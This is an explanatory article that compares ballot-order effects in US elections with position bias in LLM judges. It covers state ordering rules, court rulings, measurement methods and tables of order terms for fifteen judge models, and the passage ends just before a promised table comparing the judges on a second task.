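# What ballot order research teaches about correcting position bias in AI evaluators

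## Choosing from an ordered list: voters and AI judges

An order effect is a change in what people or machines choose that is caused only by reordering the options. Political scientists have studied it for decades on ballots, where candidates tend to win some votes at the top of the list that they would not get lower down. AI researchers see it in large language models (LLMs), the systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Developers often ask an LLM to compare two answers written by other models, and its verdict can change when the answers are swapped. The AI literature calls this position bias. An order effect is called primacy if it favours the first option shown and recency if it favours the last.

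The term "primacy" comes from psychology. *On Psychology of AI* (2025) recounts a 1946 experiment in which Solomon Asch gave people a list of words describing a person and found that the early words shaped their impression more than the later ones. Asch's participants were judging one person, whereas a voter picks one name from several, so the two effects may have different causes even though both are called primacy.

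### How US states order a ballot

State law sets the order of names on American ballots, and the rules vary by state. States most often order names by lottery or by party, according to the MIT Election Lab, a university research group on election administration. The examples below come from Ballotpedia's *Rules on the order and party affiliation of candidates on the ballot*, which describes the law in force for the November 2024 election.

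| Basis of the order | Example | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Arkansas | Whoever wins a random draw by the county election board |
| Party | Florida, general elections | Candidates of the party with the most votes for governor last time |
| Alphabet | Nevada | The earliest surname |
| Incumbency | Massachusetts | The current office-holder |
| Filing date | Illinois | The party that filed first, with a lottery for simultaneous filers |
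| Rotation | Ohio | Each candidate in turn, on different ballots |

In *Ballot Positions*, written for the Connecticut legislature, Norman-Eady (2006) reviewed how the laws of 49 states set the order of candidates on the ballot. Fourteen states used earlier election results, nine drew lots and eight used alphabetical order. The rest relied on party enrolment, an official's discretion or a mixture of methods.

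States run these lotteries differently. Before Pennsylvania's 2024 primary, candidates for the state House drew numbered tiles from a bag, and those with lower numbers were listed higher on the ballot (Votebeat, 2024). North Carolina makes one draw for almost the whole state. *State Board Randomly Determines Ballot Order for 2026 Elections* (North Carolina State Board of Elections, 2025) reports that a bingo machine produced the letter F and a coin came up tails, which meant reverse alphabetical order. In every contest except the municipal ones, surnames starting with F therefore came first, followed by E and D, and surnames starting with G came last.

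Rules based on party usually list first the party that did best in the last election, but for president, Minnesota law lists first the major party with the smallest average vote (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes). Some states use different rules for different elections. Arizona ranks parties by their last vote for governor in general elections but rotates names in primaries. *Rotation of names on ballots* (2019), in the Arizona Revised Statutes, requires officials to give every name each position on the list about equally often. Alaska rotates names by district. According to the Alaska Division of Elections' *2026 General Election Ranked Choice Ballots*, candidates for statewide office start in alphabetical order in House District 1 and rotate from there.

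### Why the order became a question of fairness

A candidate's place on the list is not evidence of fitness for office, but if it brings votes, whoever writes the ordering rule gives some candidates an advantage. In *Mecinas v. Hobbs*, a federal appeals court opinion, Rakoff (2022) cites rulings on the problem going back to 1958. That year, the Arizona Supreme Court considered a law that rotated names on paper ballots in primaries but kept them in a fixed order on voting machines. The court held that the state constitution required rotation, calling the advantage of the names at the head of a long list a "well-known fact". In Illinois, a federal court struck down a policy of breaking ties between candidates' filings in favour of incumbents, and the US Supreme Court affirmed that judgment in 1970.

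Alphabetical order is a harder case because nobody adopts it to help a particular candidate, but it favours the same surnames at every election. California's Supreme Court rejected it in *Gould v. Grubb*, and the state now orders candidates by a randomly drawn alphabet. Edwards, in *Alphabetically ordered ballots make elections less fair*, argues that alphabetical order has affected who sits in Congress and state legislatures.

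Party order has produced the sharpest disputes. In November 2019 Mark Walker, a federal trial judge, struck down Florida's rule for listing the governor's party first in every partisan race. His decision, *Final Order Following Bench Trial* (reproduced by Justia), found that the rule gave that party the extra votes a candidate gains from being listed first, which he said political circles call the "windfall vote" or "donkey vote". The Republican organisations that joined the case first argued that a change would harm them most, and later that the order gave nobody a significant advantage. In 2020 an appeals court held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to bring the suit, and Florida kept its rule.

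Arizona's rule survived too. A trial court had dismissed the challenge to it, but Rakoff revived the case in 2022. The state argued that any burden was negligible and that it needed a manageable ballot. Rakoff replied that a neutral order, such as random order or rotation, would seem to serve that purpose as well. He also explained that measurement matters in such cases because federal courts weigh the burden of an election rule against the state's reasons for it, and the burden here depends on how strong primacy is. No court decided that point for Arizona. The plaintiffs and the state agreed to end the suit a few weeks later (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Mecinas v. Hobbs*). Fischer (2026), in *Party performance decides ballot order in Arizona elections*, describes a continuing debate.

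In 2020, Joe Biden was listed first on the ballot in seventeen states and Donald Trump in fifteen, according to *Joe Biden Was Listed First on the Ballot of Seventeen States* (Ballot Access News, 2020). Even when the totals are this close, the effects of party rules don't necessarily cancel out across the country. Almost every state awards its presidential electors as a block, so votes gained in one state can't make up for votes lost in another.

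Reform continues state by state. New Jersey counties used to give some primary candidates a better spot than their rivals. According to Winger (2026), in *Last Remaining New Jersey County Agrees to Settle 2024 Lawsuit*, the last county still in court over that format conceded in August 2026 that the format would never return. Under a voluntary federal guideline for designers, which the Center for Civic Design quotes in *Ballot Order* (2025), a voting system "must not introduce bias for or against any of the contest options".

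### What an AI judge does

An LLM judge is a large language model used to assess the outputs of other models. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines it as a function, R = P(X, C), where X is the material to assess, C is the context, such as the instructions and criteria, and R is the result, which can be a score, label, ranking, preference or written explanation. According to *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Lianmin Zheng and colleagues showed in 2023 that capable models could evaluate other models at scale, but with systematic biases. The use of LLM judges spread after that year.

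In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one answer at a time and scores it. In pairwise judging, it sees two answers and picks the better one. Here is an invented pairwise prompt.

> Question: How do I keep a basil plant alive indoors?
>
> Answer 1: Put it in your sunniest window and water it when the top of the soil feels dry.
>
> Answer 2: Give it six hours of light a day and pinch off the flower buds so it keeps making leaves.
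>
> Which answer is better? Reply "1" or "2". Do not declare a tie.

And here is the same comparison in the other order.

> Question: How do I keep a basil plant alive indoors?
>
> Answer 1: Give it six hours of light a day and pinch off the flower buds so that it keeps making leaves.
>
> Answer 2: Put it in your sunniest window and water it when the top of the soil feels dry.
>
> Which answer is better? Reply "1" or "2". Do not declare a tie.

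Call the sunny-window answer A and the flower-bud answer B. A judge that replies "1" to the first prompt and "2" to the second has chosen A both times, while one that replies "1" to both has chosen A and then B, the answer listed first each time. The ban on ties is realistic, since a judge prompt printed in *J-Zero* (2026) requires exactly one winner. When two answers are about equally good, the judge must still pick one, and position is one of the few remaining differences between them.

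AI judges can favour either the earlier or the later answer. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), OpenAI's model GPT-4o-mini favoured the answer shown first, but in *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model favoured the later one when it compared summaries of texts. The direction of the bias therefore need not be fixed for a given model, and may change with the task or the wording of the prompt. In *Judging the Judges* (2025), Shi, Ma and colleagues tested 15 judges in more than 150,000 evaluations and concluded that chance could not explain the judges' position bias.

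Pairwise verdicts inform several kinds of decision, most visibly the public ranking of models on leaderboards. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) recounts that the research group LMSYS first used LLM judges as a cheap substitute for human opinion. LMSYS then built Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), where users compare two replies side by side and vote. Human and machine verdicts therefore often take the same form.

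Developers also use judges' verdicts as training labels. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one strong model labelled preferences in about 164,000 examples, the researchers trained smaller judges on those labels, and the smaller judges then guided the training of other models. Any bias in the original labels could pass to the smaller judges and then to the models they helped train. Developers also use judges for best-of-N selection, in which a model writes several answers to the same request and a judge picks the one to keep. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) lists best-of-N selection, AI-labelled training and leaderboards as processes that use judges' rankings.

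Finally, judges review work, checking whether an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, has acted as it should, or whether a program does what the client asked. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), a judge inspects a website and marks each requirement as working, broken or unverifiable. That task has no pair of answers to swap. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) accordingly recommends scoring answers separately as one way to avoid position bias. This removes the order of the answers, but the judge's instructions still have an order, and *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* found that changing the order of the scoring criteria changed scores enough to affect rankings.

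### Log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model

To turn many pairwise verdicts into one ranking, evaluators need a rule that connects quality to the chance of winning. They usually use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which works with log-odds. The odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. An even chance has odds of 1, so its log-odds are zero. Positive log-odds mean that a win is more likely than a loss.

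The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer, or each AI system, a quality score *s*, and states that the log-odds that A beats B equal the difference between their scores:

log-odds(A beats B) = *s*(A) − *s*(B)

If A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the difference is 1, so the odds that A wins are *e* to the power of 1, or about 2.72 to 1. A's chance of winning is therefore 2.72 / 3.72, or 73%. If a third answer, C, has a score of 0, then A leads it by 2 and should beat it 88% of the time, even if no judge has ever compared the two. The model is useful because a computer can find the scores that best fit the verdicts, and a few comparisons per system can then place all the systems on one scale. The Elo ratings known from chess and Chatbot Arena use the same curve in different units, with a 400-point lead multiplying the odds by ten.

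The equation has no term for position, so the model gives A a 73% chance whether the judge reads A first or second. If a judge favours the first answer, and one system's answers come first more often than they should, the fitted scores will overstate that system's quality. Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver extended the model in 1977 to include an effect of order within each pair, and *DIAL* (2026) applies this approach to LLM judges.

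### One judge, many voters

In an election, each voter chooses once, in secret. Officials can't give a voter a second ballot with the names reversed and compare the two, so nobody can observe an order effect in a single voter. Researchers can only compare groups who saw different orders. Once a ballot is cast, nobody can ask the voter which candidate he or she meant, even if two candidates share a name. In Alaska's 2026 Senate race, two candidates were named Dan Sullivan, and the incumbent went to court over the risk of confusion, as the MIT Election Lab describes.

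An evaluator can easily give an AI judge the same choice again with the order reversed. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* did this for every pair of websites it compared. The first verdict doesn't affect the second unless the evaluator copies it into the second prompt. The evaluator can also repeat the same order several times to measure how much the verdict varies when the order doesn't change. Running every pair twice doubles the computing time.

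Many voters arrive knowing whom they want, and ballot order may sway only some of the others. An AI evaluation, by contrast, often relies on one model for thousands of verdicts, so any position bias in that model can recur throughout the data. Having the model judge more pairs in the same unbalanced order only gives a more precise estimate of the distorted result. Evaluators can use a panel of different models, but the models' biases are not guaranteed to cancel.

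Elections and AI evaluations have different purposes, which also limits the remedies available to each. An election must name a winner under rules fixed in advance, and the vote itself settles who has won. Officials must count the votes as cast and cannot deduct those that a statistician attributes to a candidate's place at the top of the ballot, however good the estimate. An evaluation estimates quality, and each verdict is only evidence of that quality. The people running it may therefore declare a tie, discard a judge, adjust the figures or report that the data cannot separate two systems. In mathematics or programming, they may also be able to check the judge against a correct answer.

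Election officials and evaluators can both randomize the order of the options or rotate each option through every position. Evaluators can also calculate the effect of order and subtract it. Which of these remedies makes the result depend on the options and not on their order?

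## What an order effect is and how it is measured

To measure an order effect, keep the options exactly as they are, change only their order, and compare how often each option wins. For two options, A and B:

effect of order on A = P(A wins when shown first) − P(A wins when shown second)

The order effect is the probability that option A wins when shown first minus the probability that it wins when shown second. If A wins 55% of the time when shown first and 45% when shown second, the order effect is 10 percentage points. Subtracting cancels out A's merits, which are the same in both orders. With longer lists, researchers usually compare the first and last positions.

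### Why counting first-place wins is not enough

Massachusetts lists incumbents first, so if first-listed candidates win most races there, the reason could be their position or their incumbency. Counting wins can't separate these two causes, because voters never see the candidates in a different order.

Much early ballot research never compared voters who saw the candidates in different orders. Miller and Krosnick, in *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes* (1998), found this flaw in 18 of the 24 earlier studies they reviewed. These 18 studies checked whether candidates near the top of the list did better on average across many elections. Most of the lists were alphabetical, so any advantage might have come from the names rather than their position. People tend to like their own initials, and more people have surnames from the first half of the alphabet. In the Columbus,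 Ohio, phone book, those surnames filled 655 pages, compared with 374 for the second half. Voters might prefer an Adams to a Young wherever they appear on the ballot. Of the six studies that did compare different orders, four lacked a sound test of statistical significance, and the other two found no order effect.

Miller and Krosnick studied the 1992 elections in three Ohio counties, where officials went down a list of precincts and gave each one the next candidate order in the rotation. Because this assignment was not random, they checked whether the groups of precincts were alike. Only two of 159 tests of turnout, registration and votes cast showed a significant difference, when chance alone could have produced up to eight. The groups were therefore similar enough to fairly compare a candidate's results in different positions.

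The same problem occurs in AI data. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* that in MT-Bench, a set of questions and judgments from 2023, answers by claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first, while those by llama-13b mostly appeared first. If one model writes better answers, good answers will cluster in one position, and a raw count will suggest a position bias even in a judge that has none. After allowing for quality, Katoch and colleagues estimated a lean of 0.165 in log-odds toward the second answer. They treat this as confirmation of position bias, but their 95% confidence interval includes zero.

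Showing each pair in both orders separates the order effect from quality. With three or more answers, the Bradley–Terry model can also separate them when each pair appears in only one order. For example, a judge might see A before B, B before C, and C before A. When the log-odds that the first-shown answer wins are summed over the three comparisons, each quality score is added once and subtracted once, which leaves three times the order effect. *DIAL* proves the general condition, which is that the comparisons must contain a loop around which the order effects do not cancel. A pair shown in both orders is the shortest such loop. It is also the safest, because longer loops measure the order effect correctly only if the Bradley–Terry model describes the judge well.

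### Chance, labels and length

A judge may give different verdicts on the same prompt, so a verdict that changes after a swap does not prove an order effect. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested a model called JEV on political science tasks. In that study, 493 repeated requests produced the same winner 98.6% of the time. Swapping the options changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one task and 8.5% in another, about six times as often as repetition did. Order can also affect individual verdicts without favouring either position overall. In one of the two tasks, the model clearly leaned toward the second option on average, but in the other the changes almost cancelled out.

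Even a judge unaffected by order can reverse its verdict by chance. If it picks one answer in a pair with probability *p* each time, its two verdicts disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 50%. A judge that ignores the answers and picks the first position with probability *q* names different winners whenever it picks the same position twice. This happens with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which is never less than 50%. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), 55.4% of swaps changed the winner, so chance without an order effect can't explain all of them. Two of the judges, Llama and Qwen, fell below 50%, where the test can't distinguish chance from a mild position bias.

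*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the answer choices in law-school admission questions and found that small models' results changed on 25–30% of questions. The models gained about as many correct answers as they lost, so the changes look more like chance than position bias. This is weak evidence by itself, because a model biased toward the first choice would also gain on some questions and lose on others. Checking whether a model picks each position equally often is a more direct test.

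Many prompts call the first answer "A", so a judge that seems to favour the first position may really favour the letter. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) separated the two effects by presenting each pair in four ways, with either answer first and either answer labelled A. The judge leaned toward the label A by 0.13 to 0.23 in log-odds, and toward the answer shown first by 0.24 to 0.48. These figures are rough because the study collected only four verdicts per prompt, and whenever all four agreed, its method recorded the same log-odds, about 2.2, however strong the preference was.

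Swapping two answers can expose an order effect but not a preference for long answers, because length moves with the answer. A judge that prefers length still favors the longer answer in its new position. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models this with a length effect that changes sign after a swap and a position effect that does not. Comparisons alone cannot separate a preference for length from a preference for quality, according to *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026). Length isn't always misleading, though. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), picking the longer answer matched the reference verdict 79% of the time in one dataset and 27% in another.

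### When voters read meaning into the order

The hardest case to classify comes from North Carolina. In 2004, 2008 and 2012, the state printed party labels next to presidential candidates but not candidates for statewide judgeships. A voter who wanted the Democratic judge but didn't know the names could see that the Democrat came first for president and guess that the same was true for judges. The guess was right only if both contests listed the parties in the same order. *Ballot Design and Electoral Outcomes* (Arlotto, Belloni and colleagues, 2025) calls a difference in order a "flip".

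The latest version of their study, from July 2026, covers 13 judicial races without party labels between 2004 and 2016, six of which had a flip. The order of the judges depended on their surnames and, in 2016, on a random draw. Neither was related to party, so the researchers treat each flip as random and compare precinct results in races with and without one.

If voters guess by position, a flip makes the Democratic judge lose votes in Democratic precincts and gain votes in Republican ones. North Carolina is evenly divided, so these mistakes cancel out, and the average effect across the state was almost exactly zero. Arlotto and colleagues therefore estimated the effect separately for each level of the presidential vote. They used double machine learning, which first predicts each precinct's result from other data and then measures how much of the prediction error flips explain. Finally,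 they calculated the effect for an imaginary precinct where everyone had voted for the same party's presidential candidate, so any mistakes there must come from that party's voters.

They estimate that a flip led 12.0% of Democratic partisan voters and 15.4% of Republican ones to vote for the wrong judge. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 5.0% to 19.1% for Democrats and 7.5% to 23.3% for Republicans. The estimates also depend on the method, since a simpler regression gave 16.0% for Democrats and 4.2% for Republicans. The sample is small, with thirteen races and one coin toss per race.

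When the researchers repeated the analysis on 17 later races with party labels, the effect disappeared. That fits their explanation, but labels could also weaken ordinary primacy. The pattern across precincts is better evidence, because ordinary primacy would help the first-listed judge in both Democratic and Republican areas.

The 2016 race for the state Supreme Court shows how much could be at stake. Donald Trump was listed first in the presidential contest, and Michael Morgan, a Democrat, was listed first in the judicial one. Trump beat Hillary Clinton statewide by 49.8% to 46.2%, yet Morgan beat the Republican incumbent, Robert Edmunds, by 54.5% to 45.5%, according to an earlier version of the paper by Arlotto, Belloni and colleagues (2024). Morgan also won 52 of the 76 counties that Trump carried. A single race can't show the cause, since ordinary primacy would have helped Morgan too.

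This is an order effect by the strict definition, because reordering the judges on the ballot changes the votes, but it is neither primacy nor recency. Some voters choose the first name and others the second, depending on where their party is listed elsewhere on the ballot, because they treat position as evidence about the candidates. An AI judge could also treat position as evidence if it were told in its prompt that the answers came from a ranked list.

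### Measures for ballots

The simplest measure is the vote-share gap, a candidate's share of the vote when listed first minus the same candidate's share when listed last. It does not measure how often ballot order changes the winner. Marc Meredith and Yuval Salant illustrate this with an Australian study in which the estimated gain from first place exceeded the winning margin in 40 of 595 races, but the winner had been listed first in only five of them.

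*On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects* (Meredith and Salant, 2012) measures how a candidate's position on the ballot affects their chance of winning. It covers 7,846 local races in California, where a lottery sets the order. If order had no effect, candidates in each position would have a 40% chance of winning when five compete for two seats. In 523 such races, each position should have produced about 209 winners, but the first produced 247. Across all the races, first-listed candidates won 55.1% of the time, against an expected 50.3%.

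An order effect can be measured against an even chance or against the other candidate's result. In California's two-candidate races, the first-listed candidate won 53.1% of the time, which is 3.1 percentage points above an even chance and 6.2 points above the other candidate. A reader therefore needs to know which comparison a study uses.

### Measures for AI judges

Shi and colleagues define three measures for LLM judges. One of them, repetition stability, measures how often a judge gives the same verdict when the prompt doesn't change. The evaluator runs each prompt several times, takes the share of runs that gave the most common verdict, and averages these shares over all prompts. The score can make a judge look more consistent than it is. With two options and three runs, as in part of their experiment, at least two verdicts must agree, so a judge that chooses by coin flip scores 0.75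 on average.

Position consistency is the share of pairs in which the same answer wins in both orders. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests judges on advertising in AI answers, instead reports the share of verdicts that no longer favor the same answer after a swap. A judge can give the same verdict each time it sees the same prompt but still change its verdict when the answers are swapped. In Shi and colleagues' tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, had a repetition stability of 0.97 on MT-Bench but a position consistency of only 0.62.

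Preference fairness shows which position a judge favours. It runs from −1, for a judge that always picks the first answer, to 1, for one that always picks the second. The published formula is complicated, but for pairs without ties it reduces to the number of pairs in which the judge chose the second position in both orders, minus the number in which it chose the first in both orders, divided by the total number of pairs. A judge that is consistent on 80 pairs out of 100, picks the second position twice on 15 and picks the first twice on 5 scores 0.10. A score of zero can mean that the judge ignores position, or that it favours each position equally often.

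If a correct answer exists, researchers can also measure the judge's accuracy. Per-order accuracy is the share of single presentations the judge gets right, and both-orders accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right in both orders. *Tampered ML* (2026), which asks models to tell original machine-learning research from altered versions, shows why both matter. Models often found the original in only one order, usually the one that put it first. Even when they were right in both orders, the order often changed their stated confidence and the length of their reasoning.

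The table shows how four imaginary judges would score on average, with two options and three runs per prompt. The longer answer is correct half the time.

| Judge | Repetition stability | Position consistency | Preference fairness | Per-order accuracy | Both-orders accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1.00 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Flips a coin | 0.75 | 50% | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| Always picks the first answer | 1.00 | 0% | −1 | 50% | 0% |
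| Always picks the longer answer | 1.00 | 100% | 0 | 50% | 50% |

The last three judges have the same per-order accuracy, although they fail for different reasons. The judge that picks the longer answer has perfect stability and consistency, so these measures can't show that a judge is good.

### The order term

The order term, *b*, measures the strength of an order effect inside the Bradley–Terry model:

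log-odds(first-shown answer wins) = *s*(first) − *s*(second) + *b*

A positive *b* means primacy and a negative *b* means recency. In *BayesJudge*, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an order term of about −2.35 when comparing summaries. Among the 908 pairs on which its verdict depended on order, it chose whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 pairs and whichever came first for one.

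Some judges give probabilities instead of a single verdict. Without an order effect, the probabilities a judge gives the first-shown answer in the two orders must add up to 100%, and *Who can we trust?* (2026) treats any other total as a sign of position bias. Suppose a judge gives A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first, and B a 60% chance when B comes first. The total is 130%, so the judge favours the first position. The log-odds of these two probabilities are 0.85 and 0.41. Their average, 0.63, measures the order effect. Half their difference, 0.22, measures A's lead in quality, which would give A a 55% chance if position had no effect.

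### Putting ballots and judges on one scale

If two options are equally good, their quality scores cancel and only the order term is left. Liu and colleagues give the conversion:

P(first wins) − P(second wins) = tanh(*b* / 2)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a function that converts any number to a value between −1 and 1. The table applies the formula to three cases. The 19.4-point gap comes from Grant's study of Texas elections, and the order term of 1.42 comes from estimates for fifteen LLM judges.

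| Case | Share when first | Share when second | Gap | Order term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even contest, small effect | 51% | 49% | 2 points | 0.04 |
| Even contest, large effect | 59.7% | 40.3% | 19.4 points | 0.39 |
| LLM judge, equally good answers | 80.5% | 19.5% | 61 points | 1.42 |

The judge's order term is more than three times that of the larger ballot effect, but the two figures measure different things because a ballot figure is an average over many voters. If 98% of voters have made up their minds and are evenly split, and the other 2% always pick the first name, the first name wins 51% to 49%. This gives an order term of 0.04, even though order has no effect on most of these voters and completely determines the choice of the rest.

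Evidence from real elections suggests that settled preferences limit the effect. In *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, Ho and Imai studied California's statewide elections from 1978 to 2002. In general elections, they detected an effect on minor-party candidates but did not detect one on major-party candidates.

The judge's figure, by contrast, describes a pair of equal quality, where order has the most influence. If one answer leads by 3 in log-odds and the order term is still 1.42, the better answer wins 99% of the time when shown first and 83% when shown second. That is a gap of 16 points, compared with 61 for the equal pair. For a closer comparison, researchers would need to measure the order effect among undecided voters alone, which the secret ballot prevents.

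## How large order effects are, and which way they run

### What first place is worth on a ballot

Miller and Krosnick tested 118 races in Ohio's 1992 general election, from president down to county offices, in the counties that contain Columbus, Cleveland and Cincinnati. They found a reliable order effect in 48% of the races, or about 57. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about six. The effects nearly always favoured the candidate listed first, by an average of 2.5%. In the other races, they could not distinguish the effect from zero.

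Miller and Krosnick concluded that effects of this size had probably done little harm to American democracy. In *The Effects of Ballot Position on Election Outcomes*, Koppell and Steen (2004) called that conclusion premature. They argued that general election results show nothing about party primaries, where party labels can't help voters choose because every candidate has the same one. Where one party dominates, its primary may also be the only real contest. They added that Miller and Krosnick had given small and large precincts equal weight, though Koppell and Steen couldn't tell whether this had affected the results.

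Koppell and Steen studied New York City's 1998 Democratic primary. The city rotated the order of names from precinct to precinct, while most of New York State used one order everywhere. The rotation grew out of a court ruling against a 1970 law that listed incumbents first. The city had 5,616 precincts, with about 80 voters each, and Democrats competed in 79 contests for posts ranging from governor to local party official.

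Their method counts votes by ballot line instead of by candidate. When four names rotate evenly, each candidate is listed first in about a quarter of the precincts. Without an order effect, the first line should therefore receive about 25% of the votes, or a third if three candidates are running. The table shows each line's share in the four statewide contests, and the final column gives the first line's share minus the last line's.

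| Contest | First line | Second line | Third line | Fourth line | First minus last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | 27.3% | 24.0% | 23.5% | 25.3% | 2.0 points |
| US Senator | 26.8% | 25.1% | 24.0% | 24.0% | 2.8 points |
| Lieutenant governor | 34.9% | 33.3% | 31.8% | – | 3.1 points |
| Attorney general | 27.2% | 25.2% | 23.9% | 23.7% | 3.5 points |

In all four contests, the first position received more than an even share of votes, by 1.6 to 2.3 points. In the race for governor, the last position also did better than the two in the middle. Being listed last may therefore attract some votes too, although no other statewide contest showed that pattern.

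Local contests produced larger but noisier estimates. First place received more than an even share in 67 of 75, with a median advantage of 3.6 points. The results ranged from a loss of 10.6 points to a gain of 11.4. Each local contest covers few precincts, so some of the extreme values are probably due to chance. The advantage was statistically significant in 17 individual local contests, while chance would produce about four at most. With the statewide contests included, 71 of 79 favoured first place. That is weaker evidence than 71 heads in 79 coin tosses, because many of the contests shared the same voters.

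In seven of the 71 contests, the first-place advantage was larger than the winner's margin of victory. If officials had listed the runner-up first in every precinct, the runner-up might well have won. Order did not necessarily decide the actual results, since rotation had spread the advantage among the candidates. The count of seven may be too low, because in a two-candidate contest, always listing the same candidate first would move the margin by twice the advantage.

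*Candidate Name Order Effects in New Hampshire* (MacInnis, Miller and colleagues, 2021) found primacy effects in primaries and also in general elections where the ballot gave each party its own column, which makes a candidate's party hard to miss.

Texas has produced some of the largest estimates. Each county draws its own ballot order at random for party primaries and runoffs, so one statewide contest has many independent orderings. Grant (2017), in *The Ballot Order Effect Is Huge*, analysed 24 statewide contests from 2014. Moving from last place to first raised a candidate's share by nearly ten points in judicial and other low-profile contests, but by much less in a few prominent ones. One contest had a gap of 19.4 points, an outlier about twice the usual figure for low-profile races.

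### Elections where first place made little difference

Krosnick, Miller and Tichy (2004) reported in *An Unrecognized Need for Ballot Reform* that George W. Bush's share of the 2000 presidential vote in California was about nine points higher where he was listed first than where he was listed last. This is the most surprising estimate, because almost every voter knew who he was.

California rotates the order of statewide candidates across its 80 Assembly districts rather than its thousands of precincts. With seven presidential candidates, each was listed first in only 11 or 12 districts. Support for a Republican can differ by tens of points between a district in San Francisco and one in Orange County, so the estimate depends heavily on how well the researchers adjusted for those differences. A small error in that adjustment could create or hide an effect of several points.

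However, Alvarez, Sinclair and Hasen's *How Much Is Enough?* (2006) found little consistent evidence that being listed first helped candidates in California's 1998 general election. Ho and Imai, whose California data include the 2000 election, detected no effect on major-party candidates in general elections. These results make it hard to accept Bush's nine-point gain as a typical effect of ballot order on a famous candidate.

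The contrary evidence is also limited. A study of 80 districts can miss an effect of one or two points, so failing to find one doesn't show that the effect is zero. Results from well-publicised general elections, with party labels on the ballot, don't rule out larger effects in a primary for a minor office. Alvarez, Sinclair and Hasen's result is best read as a reason not to carry an estimate from one kind of election to another, whether the estimate is small, like Ohio's 2.5%, or large, like the ten points in Texas.

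Even so, the order effects that researchers detect on ballots usually favor the candidate listed first. The advantage is two or three percentage points in many ordinary contests and about ten in the low-profile Texas races, though in some contests it is too small to detect.

### Fifteen judges on the same answers

Early evidence suggested that AI judges also favor the first option. When Lianmin Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench in 2023, they had three models judge pairs of similar answers in both orders. Claude-v1 favored whichever answer came first on 75% of the pairs and whichever came second on none. The figures were 50% and about 1% for GPT-3.5, and 30% and 5% for GPT-4, the most consistent of the three.

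Newer judges don't all favor the same position. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* tested fifteen models on the same task. The study built pools of 30 answers to factual questions from true and false statements, so the quality of each answer was known. Five answers in each pool were entirely correct. Every judge compared every pair in both orders, for 870 comparisons per pool.

The table lists the order terms from strongest recency to strongest primacy. The last column converts each term into the first answer's chance of winning when the two answers are equally good.

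| Judge | Pools | Order term | Chance that the first answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | −2.40 | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | −1.30 | 21% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | −0.84 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | −0.31 | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | −0.08 | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2 | +0.01 | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | +0.05 | 51% |
| Phi-4 | 10 | +0.32 | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | +0.35 | 59% |
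| GPT-5.1 | 3 | +0.95 | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 10 | +1.08 | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | +1.18 | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | +1.36 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | +1.42 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 5 | +1.74 | 85% |

Ten of the terms are positive and five are negative, but three are so close to zero that their sign means little. Nine are larger than 0.8 in absolute value. At that size, a judge picks the answer in its favoured position in about 70% or more of the pairs where neither answer is better. Each judge answered each prompt only once, so these percentages describe how its verdicts divide across many equal pairs, not how often it would change its verdict if given the same prompt again.

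Knowing who developed a judge doesn't help predict whether it favours the first or second answer. DeepSeek's four models include the ones with the strongest recency and the strongest primacy in the table. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini favoured the second answer, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 favoured the first.

Better judges did not have reliably smaller order terms either. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 picked out all five correct answers in every pool they judged, yet their order terms lie between 0.95 and 1.42. They could still find every correct answer because order matters mainly on close pairs and each pair appeared in both orders. These four judges also had less of the preference for elaborate wording that misled several cheaper ones, but their order effects had not shrunk in the same way. DeepSeek-Coder had an order term of +1.74, but it found only 12% of the correct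 answers, so that figure describes a judge that could barely tell good answers from bad.

Some of the strongest models judged very few pools. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged one, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged two. A pool contains hundreds of comparisons, but they all involve the same 30 answers and the same prompt. The +1.36 is therefore reasonable evidence that Claude Opus 4.8 favoured the first answer in that test, but weak evidence of how it would behave on another task.

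### The same judge on a different task

*BayesJudge* tested three of the same models on a different kind of text, so its results can be used to check whether an order term carries over. The models compared news summaries written by 16 summarisation systems. They saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

Its coefficient, β, is on a different scale from the order terms for factual answers. The researchers' model adds β to the score of the summary shown first and subtracts β from the other's, so the log-odds between the two move by 2β. Claude Haiku 4.5's published coefficient is −2.35, which makes its order term −4.70. The table doubles all three coefficients to make them comparable with the factual-answer terms.

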